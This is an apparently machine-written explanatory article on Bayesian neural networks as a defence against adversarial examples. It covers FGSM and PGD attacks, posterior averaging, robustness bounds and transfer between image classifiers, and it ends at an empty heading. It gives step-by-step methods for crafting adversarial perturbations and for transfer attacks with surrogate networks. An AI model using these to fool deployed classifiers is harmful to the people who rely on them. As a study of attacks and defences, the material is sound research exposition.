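# Bayesian neural networks as a defence against adversarial attacks

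## Adversarial examples and Bayesian neural networks: the background

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of them. To classify an input, the user samples several networks from the distribution and averages their predictions. Researchers have valued these models mainly because the spread of the predictions gives some idea of how uncertain the model is. Several groups have also proposed them as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. Researchers disagree about whether this defence works. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) argues that it can, and *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) argues that it does not.

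### What an adversarial example is

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights $w$ to lower a loss $L(w, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves the weights alone and works on the pixels. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most while staying within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

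$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w, x + \delta, y)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most $\epsilon$. The images the attacker can produce this way form the "epsilon-ball" around $x$. If the network misclassifies $x + \delta^{*}$, that image is an adversarial example; otherwise, the attack has failed on $x$.

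Changes too small to bother a human viewer can flip a prediction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this to the way small changes add up across many dimensions. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$, an attacker can shift the sum by $\epsilon m n$ by moving each pixel by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. An MNIST image (a handwritten digit) has 784 pixels, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 shifts the sum by about $78m$. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its signs do not match those of the weights, so the contributions largely cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs behave linearly enough over short distances for the same arithmetic to apply.

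### How attackers find them: FGSM and PGD

For a neural network the maximisation above has no closed-form solution, and attackers approximate it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss and backpropagates it as in training, but continues back to the pixels. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether raising or lowering that pixel would increase the loss. The attacker uses only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the result must also be a valid image, so the attacker clips any pixel value outside the permitted range.

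FGSM finds the true maximum for logistic regression. For a deep network, it relies on the gradient at $x$ still being informative at a distance of $\epsilon$, which is often only roughly the case, but it still causes many errors. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a maxout network (a type of deep network then in use) to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on the adversarial inputs.

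*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as an attack built for speed, and notes that several small steps do better than one large one. The usual multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

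Here $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection back into the $\epsilon$-ball. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss. It runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the epsilon-ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
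4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, and clip to the valid range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is used up.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. An attacker with more time can restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss. To test how much restarts help, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is based on experiments with single networks and is not a proven result.

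Adversarial training uses this attack during training. At each step, the trainer computes adversarial examples against the current network, usually with PGD, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. This amounts to minimising over $w$ the average of $\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)$. Researchers use adversarial training as the standard for comparing other defences because, as Feng and colleagues observe, only robustness obtained this way has survived years of attacks at the usual perturbation budgets.

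### Budgets and robust accuracy

A robustness figure means little without its budget and the pixel scale that goes with it. Feng and colleagues use the values that most of the literature has settled on, with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Images | Budget, 0–1 scale | Same budget, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing, greyscale | 0.1 | 25.5 |
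| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 |

The MNIST budget is nearly ten times that for CIFAR-10 because MNIST digits are close to pure black and white. Each pixel records "ink" or "no ink", so a human can still read a digit after changes that would ruin a photograph. The budget still has a ceiling, because Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey that no classifier could identify.

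Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A Bayesian network's prediction is the class with the highest probability after averaging over draws. All three datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. A model under attack can score lower because the attacker is steering it away from the right answer.

Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Their adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. A failed attack does not establish that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, so robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound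 on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower the measured figure.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the full model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute any gradient. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on Bayesian neural networks, the white-box attacker can also draw networks from the defender's distribution. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may know roughly what kind of network it is and what data it was trained on. This attacker usually trains a substitute network, computes the perturbation on it, and hopes that the perturbation also fools the target. An attacker with query access falls between the two. It can submit inputs and observe the outputs but receives no gradients, so it has to work out from the outputs alone how to perturb the input.

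Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients. It was 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independent copy trained in the same way, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images. A defence that performs well against perturbations made on another network may therefore be much weaker against an attacker with access to the model itself, so a claim of robustness has to hold in the white-box setting unless its authors state otherwise.

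### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, which expresses a mild preference for small weights. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well a network with weights $w$ accounts for the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

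$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

Weights that fit the data well and are plausible under the prior have high posterior density. With a large network and a finite dataset, many weight settings meet both conditions, and the posterior covers all of them.

For a new input $x$, the Bayesian answer is the posterior predictive, which averages the class probabilities of all these networks in proportion to their posterior density. In practice one averages over $M$ posterior draws $w_1, \dots, w_M$, each of them a complete network:

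$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

Suppose three posterior draws give the label "7" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The average is 0.65, so the combined model still answers "7", but less confidently than the first two draws and in disagreement with the third. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found disagreement this large on some CIFAR-10 test images, where the true label's probability swung between near 1 and near 0 across successive draws.

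The integral $p(D)$ runs over every weight at once, and no formula solves it because a network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights. Brute force is also infeasible. Trying just ten values for each weight would take $10^{100}$ evaluations for a toy network of 100 weights, and practical networks have hundreds of thousands or many millions. The integral in the posterior predictive raises the same difficulty. Researchers therefore approximate these integrals for all but the smallest Bayesian neural networks, and *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the methods into those that use sampling and those that use optimisation.

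### Three ways to obtain draws

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the leading sampling method. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where high posterior density corresponds to low ground. Each round gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion in many small "leapfrog" steps, each of which needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for simulation errors. The test compares the densities at two points, so the unknown $p(D)$ cancels. If the sampling goes on long enough, the draws follow the true posterior, so researchers treat HMC as the reference method. However, it requires a great deal of computation. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 leapfrog steps per draw, spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and kept 720 draws after discarding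 the early ones. They put the total at more than 60 million passes over the training data. Feng and colleagues give the method's practical limit as a few hundred thousand parameters. Even a run as large as Izmailov and colleagues' does not sample the posterior perfectly. Different chains agreed well on most predictions, but some individual weights showed clearly that the chains had not explored the same regions.

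Variational inference replaces the sampling problem with a fitting problem. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, where closeness means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big(\log p(D \mid w)\big) + \log p(D)$$

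The last term does not depend on $q$, so it does not affect the optimisation. The remaining terms trade off staying near the prior against fitting the data. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) give each weight its own Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and learn both by backpropagation. To draw a network, one samples a standard normal number $z$ for each weight and sets the weight to $\mu + \sigma z$. This only doubles the number of parameters, and each new draw takes very little compute. However, $q$ is a single Gaussian around one solution and treats the weights as independent, while the true posterior has a complicated shape with many peaks that appear separate. More computing time does not fix this, because no Gaussian of this form matches the true posterior.

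Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to prevent overfitting, and practitioners normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They pass the same input through the network $T$ times, switching off a new random set of units each time, and average the results, treating each pass as an approximate posterior draw. They justify this by proving that dropout training approximately minimises a KL divergence to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered model built from probability distributions over functions. The method works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining, and the only extra computation is $T$ forward passes, which can run in parallel. But all the draws come from one trained network and share its underlying weights,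 and how much they vary depends on the dropout rate as well as on the data.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble also averages several networks, but it trains each one separately from a different random starting point. It does not require a prior or a posterior, and it produces a small, fixed set of networks, whereas variational inference produces a Gaussian from which the user can draw any number of new ones. Training compute and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks in the ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presents the method as a non-Bayesian alternative.

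Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched the predictions of their HMC reference more closely than standard variational inference did. Separate training runs land in different regions of the weight space, which seems to capture more of the posterior's variety than a careful fit around a single solution. Whether a method is called Bayesian is therefore a poor guide to how well it reproduces the true posterior predictive, and experimental results for one approximation do not automatically carry over to another.

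## The argument that a family of models is harder to attack than one model

An attacker who wants to fool a single network needs to find one flaw in it. If the defender instead has a thousand slightly different networks, a perturbation that exploits a flaw in one may not affect the rest, so the attack seems harder. This is the basic argument for Bayesian neural networks as a defence. Bortolussi and colleagues make the bolder claim that the posterior average can withstand gradient-based attacks even when the networks drawn from the posterior are vulnerable to them. An example below shows that this can happen. How much it helps depends on what the defender does with the draws and on which single network the defender could have used instead.

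### Three defenders

A defender can use a distribution over networks in several ways, which discussions of Bayesian robustness often conflate.

The averaging defender answers with the class that has the highest posterior predictive probability. With enough draws, the answer is practically the same every time, so the attacker faces a fixed function, though one that takes a lot of compute to evaluate.

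The random-draw defender answers each query with a newly drawn network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) requires the draw to be independent of the input, so that an attacker cannot influence which network is drawn. The attacker must choose a perturbation before the draw and can at best maximise the probability that it fools the drawn network.

The rejecting defender also averages, but declines to answer when the result is too uncertain. Feng and colleagues frame this as "selective prediction". The defender rejects any input for which the entropy of the averaged probabilities exceeds a threshold. This entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. It can be high either because the individual draws are unsure or because they disagree. Two draws that both answer 50:50 have the same average as two draws that are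 certain of opposite answers. To reject on disagreement alone, the defender has to subtract the average entropy of the individual draws from the entropy of the average, which leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose that in a two-class problem, six of ten draws give the true label of an attacked image a probability of 0.9, and the other four give it 0.1. The average probability is 0.58.

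- The averaging defender is right every time.
- The random-draw defender is wrong on 40% of queries.
- The rejecting defender finds an entropy of 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69, and refuses under almost any threshold.

If the attacker fools two more draws, the average probability of the correct class falls to 0.42. The averaging defender is then wrong every time, while the random-draw defender's error rate rises only to 60%. The entropy is unchanged, so the rejecting defender still refuses to answer. The attacker must fool nearly all the draws to get a wrong answer from this defender.

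A result about one defender is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) lists Bayesian networks among the randomised defences, but the theoretical result it cites for them concerns the posterior average.

### The premises

For the averaging defender, the argument needs four premises:

1. One perturbation has to defeat most of the family.
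2. Different members have different weaknesses.
3. The attacker cannot optimise against all the members at once.
4. The right comparison for the family is one typical member.

*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), which combines Bayesian networks with adversarial training, states the first premise from the attacker's side: against random weights, the attacker seeks one distortion that fools a majority of the possible networks. This is nearly right for the averaging defender, but an average also depends on how confident each network is. If three draws give the true label 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, the average is 0.37, so one confident draw outweighs two hesitant ones. Against a random-draw defender, the attacker doesn't need a majority, because every additional draw it fools raises the error rate a little.

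Whether the networks in a family have different weaknesses has to be tested, since adversarial perturbations often transfer even between networks trained separately. It also depends on how the defender sampled the networks. Samples from a fitted Gaussian or from Monte Carlo dropout all come from a single solution, so they probably share more weaknesses than networks from distant parts of the posterior.

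The third premise fails for a white-box attacker, who can follow the gradient of the average output of many draws (expectation over transformation). Averaging multiplies the compute needed but does not split the perturbation budget, because the attacker sends the same perturbed image to every member and can still change each pixel by the full $\epsilon$. The premise does describe an attacker who uses only one draw. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) notes that the gradient from a single pass through a random network can point in an unrepresentative direction, which makes the loss harder to increase. An experimenter who attacks this way may overestimate the defence.

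The advantage of a family depends on which single network it is compared with. A defender who uses a single network does not have to pick a random member of the family. They could use the member that does best on held-out attacks, the network at the centre of the distribution, or a network trained in the ordinary way, which Feng and colleagues use as their comparison. A family may be four times harder to fool than its typical member and still no harder to fool than one of these.

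### What can be proved

Part of the argument is a theorem. Write $p_w(x)$ for the probability that network $w$ gives to the true label, and $L(p) = -\ln p$ for the cross-entropy loss. Let $\mathbb{E}_w$ be the average over draws, and let every maximum run over perturbations $\delta$ within the budget. Then

$$\max_{\delta} L\big(\mathbb{E}_w\, p_w(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta} \mathbb{E}_w\, L\big(p_w(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_w \max_{\delta} L\big(p_w(x+\delta)\big)$$

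The left-hand term is the loss of a defender who averages the draws, under the best possible attack on that average. The middle term is the average loss of the draws when one shared perturbation is applied to all of them. The right-hand term is the average loss when the attacker tailors a separate perturbation to each draw, so it describes a typical draw attacked alone.

The left inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. The function $-\ln p$ is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards, so the loss of an average probability is never more than the average of the losses. For example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss of the average is 0.69 and the average of the losses is 1.20. Jensen's inequality holds at every $\delta$, including the one that maximises the left-hand term.

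The right inequality holds because each draw's loss at any shared perturbation is at most its loss at its own worst perturbation. Averaging over the draws preserves this relation for every shared perturbation, including the worst one.

The proof does not use Bayes' rule, so the chain holds for any distribution over networks, including a deep ensemble or a badly fitted Gaussian. It also holds against an attacker of unlimited skill. The averaging defender's loss under attack is therefore never higher than the members' average loss under attack.

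The two inequalities become equalities under different conditions:

- The left one is an equality when, at some perturbation that maximises the average loss, all the draws give the true label the same probability. Any spread in those probabilities makes the loss of the average strictly smaller at that point.
- The right one is an equality when a single perturbation is the worst possible for every draw at once. The draws need not be identical for this. If each network computes a weighted sum of pixels, its worst perturbation depends only on the signs of its weights, so networks whose weights differ in size but agree in sign all share it.

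A family whose members share a worst perturbation, and give the true label the same probability there, gains nothing from averaging.

The two outer terms also give an attacker a different objective from the middle one. Liu and colleagues maximise the middle term. Feng and colleagues recommend maximising the left-hand one, because the perturbation that most increases the draws' average loss is not always the one that most damages their average prediction.

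The theorem does not compare the average with the best member. If two networks ignore their input, and one always gives the true label a probability of 0.8 while the other always gives it 0.2, their averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69 whatever the attacker does. This is lower than the average of the two losses, 0.92, but the better network alone has a loss of 0.22, so anyone who could identify it would do better to use only that one.

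The chain also uses true maxima, which a real attack may not reach. If the attack gets close to the maximum for single networks but not for averages, the measured gap will exaggerate the benefit of averaging.

### Why a lower loss can go with more errors

The theorem is about loss, while robust accuracy counts errors. But the proof of the right-hand inequality doesn't use convexity, so the inequality also holds when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The random-draw defender's error rate under attack therefore never exceeds the average of the members' error rates when each is attacked separately. This means the defender never does worse than the worst member, as Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove.

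The averaging defender has no such guarantee, because the left inequality does need convexity and an error count is not convex. Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) prove a weaker bound for two-class problems in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*. They show that a weighted vote's error rate on perturbed inputs is at most twice the average risk of its voters on the same inputs, because whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of its weight is on the wrong class.

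The factor of two makes the bound loose. If 49% of the voters are wrong on every image, the majority vote is always right, yet the bound allows it an error of 98%. The vote becomes wrong on every image only when the share of wrong voters passes half, for example at 51%. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (2021) traces the unperturbed version of the bound to Langford and Shawe-Taylor in 2002, and notes that it comes close to zero only if the average voter's error does. This is a serious limitation under attack, because the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative once the voters are wrong more than half the time.

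Dbouk and Shanbhag construct a case in which averaging does worse than either member. There are two data points in the plane, $(-1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and the first occurs with probability $p$. The correct answer at both is the class that corresponds to a positive score. Each classifier's score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates:

| Classifier | Score at $(-1, 2)$ | Score at $(-1, -2)$ | Error rate under attack |
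|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $(1, 1)$ | 1, right | −3, wrong | $1-p$ |
| Weights $(1, -1)$ | −3, wrong | 1, right | $p$ |
| Sum of the two | −2, wrong | −2, wrong | 1 |

The attacker may move a point by a straight-line distance of less than $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. This changes either member's score by less than 1, so each member keeps its one correct answer. Adding the scores cancels the second coordinate and leaves twice the first, which is negative at both points, so the combined classifier gets both points wrong.

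The classifiers here combine scores, but averaging probabilities gives the same result. If a score $s$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2s})$ for the correct class, then at the first point the members give 0.881 and 0.002, and the average is 0.44. The loss of this average is 0.82, while the members' losses average 3.06. The theorem holds by a wide margin, but the averaged classifier still misclassifies every point, because one member is wrong with great confidence and the other is right with less.

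The averaged classifier in this example errs even without an attack, but a small change to the example fixes this. Suppose the points are instead $(0.1, 2)$ and $(0.1, -2)$, each equally likely, and the attacker can move a point by up to 0.5. Each member still classifies one point correctly and the other wrongly, with or without an attack. The averaged classifier now classifies both points correctly without an attack. But its decision depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, which the attacker can change by moving the point just over 0.1. Averaging therefore raises clean accuracy from 50% to 100% and lowers robust accuracy from 50% to 0%.

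Dbouk and Shanbhag's example shows that averaging has no worst-case guarantee, even when all the members are robust. They add that it does not imply that averaged ensembles are inherently more vulnerable.

### A worked example with 784 pixels

An example with as many inputs as an MNIST image shows how the argument can succeed against one attacker and fail against another. Each network in the family is a two-class classifier whose logit (the score before conversion to a probability) for the true class is

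$$z_w(\delta) = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i \delta_i$$

A positive logit $z$ means a correct answer, and the probability of the true class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Every network has a logit of 1 on the unperturbed image. The weights are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so each weight has a small part that all the networks share and a much larger part that differs between them.

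Against a single draw, the attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the logit by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The average absolute weight is about 0.0407, so the sum is about 31.9, and the logit reaches zero at a budget of $1/31.9$, or about 0.031.

Averaging the logit over all draws cancels the parts peculiar to each draw and leaves only the shared part, so the averaged logit is $1 + 0.01\sum_i \delta_i$. Averaging probabilities gives the same decisions. At any fixed perturbation, the draws' logits spread symmetrically around that value, so the averaged probability is above one half exactly when the averaged logit is above zero. The attacker's best move is now to lower every pixel by $\epsilon$, which reduces the averaged logit by $7.84\epsilon$ and changes the decision at a budget of about 0.128.

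The average therefore withstands a budget four times as large as a typical draw does. At a budget of 0.1, an attacker who can tailor the perturbation to a typical draw lowers its logit to about −2.2, while no attack lowers the average logit below 0.22. The average is robust here although the individual networks are vulnerable, which matches the claim of Bortolussi and colleagues. The three terms of the theorem at this budget are about 0.59, 0.59 and 2.30. Nearly all of the gain comes from the right-hand inequality, because the draws have different worst perturbations. A defender who uses a random draw also does well, since the best shared perturbation fools only about 6% of draws.

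At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 the outcome depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose the attacker draws some networks, averages their weights and moves every pixel by 0.3 against the sign of the result:

| Networks the attacker uses | Pixels moved in the harmful direction | Logit of the full average | Share of fresh draws fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.63 | 7% |
| 10 | 74% | −0.11 | 60% |
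| 100 | 98% | −1.24 | 99.8% |
| The whole distribution | 100% | −1.35 | 99.9% |

A perturbation computed from one draw lowers that network's logit to about −8.6 but has little effect on the others. The part of a weight specific to one draw is usually larger than the shared part, so the sign of a single draw's weight agrees with the shared direction at only 58% of pixels. The changes at the other 42% work against the attack, leaving a net 16% of its possible effect. The full effect on the average would be $0.3 \times 7.84 = 2.35$, and 16% of that lowers the logit from 1 to 0.63.

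Averaging more draws cancels their peculiarities for the attacker as well as the defender, so an experimenter who stopped at too few draws would wrongly report a robust model. The break-even point is about eight draws. With ten, the average falls, and an attacker who knows the mean weights lowers it to −1.35. That perturbation also fools more than 99.9% of the individual networks, even though it is far from the worst perturbation for any of them.

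At this budget the random-draw defender is therefore wrong almost every time. The rejecting defender does little better. The entropy of the averaged prediction is about 0.52 on the attacked image and 0.58 on the clean one, so any entropy threshold that accepts the clean image also accepts the attacked one. Disagreement between the draws rises from zero to about 0.01. A very strict threshold on disagreement would catch the attack, but only because the example is set up so that all the networks agree perfectly on the clean image.

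### The single network that does equally well

The family is four times as robust as a typical draw, but no more robust than one ordinary network whose 784 weights all equal 0.01. That network's logit is $1 + 0.01\sum_i \delta_i$, the same as the average's, so it gives the same answer as the family for every $\delta$, and the same perturbation fools both at a budget of 0.128. A defender might need to fit the whole distribution to find this network, but could then discard the distribution without losing any robustness.

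Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove a similar result for deeper networks. They consider a two-class network $f$ whose weights follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They treat the output as linear in the weights near $\mu$ and use a standard approximation to the logistic function. The averaged prediction then has the logit

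$$z(x) = \frac{f_\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, g^\top \Sigma\, g}}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The denominator is always positive, so the average and the mean-weight network agree on the class of every input. Uncertainty about the weights makes the prediction less confident and leaves the decision boundary where it was. Kristiadi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a practitioner can add uncertainty estimates to a trained network without risking its accuracy. It also means that, as far as the approximation holds, both models have the same adversarial examples.

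That qualification means averaging could still help the defender. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, and if a posterior has several separate peaks, its mean may lie between them, where the network could be useless. Kristiadi and colleagues also note that Monte Carlo dropout does not preserve the boundary in this way. Averaging over such a distribution can produce a function that no single member computes, and that function might be more robust than any member. The general argument about families gives no reason to expect this, so a defender who claims it needs separate evidence.

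### What averaging removes and what it keeps

In the worked example, averaging removes the weaknesses on which the members disagree and keeps those they share. Changing the shared part of the weights, with the standard deviation still at 0.05, shows how much depends on the balance between the two:

| Mean weight | Budget that defeats a typical draw | Budget that defeats the average | Average's logit under a one-draw attack at 0.3 |
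|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | None | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.128 | 0.63 |
| 0.03 | 0.027 | 0.043 | −2.19 |

A typical draw is about equally fragile in all three rows, so testing members one at a time would barely tell these families apart. The average is immune in the first row, but in the last it is only about 1.6 times as hard to defeat as a typical draw, and an attacker who has seen a single network can defeat it easily.

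Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early test of the idea that individual networks have "strange quirks" that averaging would remove. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, each with a different random seed for its initial weights, dropout and order of training data, and attacked the ensemble with a budget of 0.25. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when they designed the perturbations against the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when they designed them against only one member. Most of what fooled a single member also fooled the average of all twelve, so these networks resembled the bottom row of the table much more than the top one.

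## Why one perturbation fools many networks

The twelve networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked classified handwritten digits, which leaves open whether networks trained on harder images also share weaknesses with one another. Researchers test this by measuring transfer, which is how often a perturbation computed on one network (the surrogate) also fools another (the target). Transfer would be rare if the members of a family had mostly separate weaknesses.

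### How often perturbations transfer

In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) measured transfer on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The target was a publicly available ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the surrogates were up to fifteen other ResNet-50s, each trained separately on the same photographs. The attack was 50 steps of I-FGSM (PGD without the random start) with a budget of 4/255. When there were several surrogates, the attack used a different one at each step. Gubri and colleagues attacked only photographs that the target classified correctly.

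| Separately trained surrogates | Passes over the training data | Photographs on which the unseen target failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 57.8% |
| 2 | 260 | 74.3% |
| 5 | 650 | 92.8% |
| 15 | 1,950 | 98.3% |

The first row gives the premise some support. About 42% of the perturbations computed on one network failed on another with the same design and training data, so each network has some weaknesses of its own. The last row matters more for a defender, because it shows that 98% of the photographs have a perturbation within the budget that fools a network the attacker has never seen. The networks therefore share a weakness on nearly every photograph, in addition to their individual ones, and an attacker with a sample of networks can find it. A white-box attacker on a Bayesian network can draw as large a sample as they like.

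If every ResNet-50 trained this way were as easy to fool as that one target, an average of 1.7% of the networks would survive each perturbation. In a vote, at least half of them could therefore survive on at most 3.4% of the photographs. This is a rough estimate from a single target, and the true figure could differ.

Perturbations transfer less well between different designs. Those computed on a single ResNet-50 surrogate fooled a DenseNet-121 on 23% of photographs and an EfficientNet-B0 on 13%. This does little to protect a Bayesian network, because its posterior is usually a distribution over the weights of one design.

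### Predictive but fragile features

Why would networks with different weights have the same weakness? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to the data. They call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature. In a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

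$$\mathbb{E}\big(y\, f(x)\big) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big(\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big) > 0$$

A feature is predictive but fragile if it helps a network classify inputs but a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is fragile. If a dataset contains fragile features, networks trained on it will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool all the networks that rely on them.

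Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features really carry information about the class, with an experiment that runs as follows.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinarily trained network answers "cat".
3. Label the perturbed image "cat". To a person it is still a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on a whole dataset of such images.
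5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The second network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the normal data. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. If adversarial perturbations were only noise that exploited accidental quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing useful and scored about 10% on CIFAR-10.

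Gabriel Goh objected that some robust information might leak into the relabelled images, since a perturbation towards "cat" could make a dog look very slightly more like a cat, even to a human. He found that this leak could explain a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem. Ilyas and colleagues relabelled every image in a class as the same other class, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". A network that relied on the visible features would then learn consistently wrong answers and do worse than chance on the real test set. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

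They also used this dataset to test transfer, training five architectures on the relabelled images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations after ordinary training. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if networks share fragile features.

The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them learns nothing that generalises. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Averaging the predictions of several networks ought to work well against weaknesses that the networks do not share.

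Bayesian averaging has no obvious effect on weaknesses that the networks share. All posterior draws depend on the same training data, and weights that use a predictive feature fit that data better. This raises their posterior density even if the feature is fragile, meaning that a small perturbation can change it. A prior could in principle penalise fragile features, but the usual Gaussian prior centred on zero only favours small weights. Ilyas and colleagues removed many of the fragile features by editing the data. They rebuilt each training image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a considerably more robust classifier.

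### Attackers who build a Bayesian surrogate

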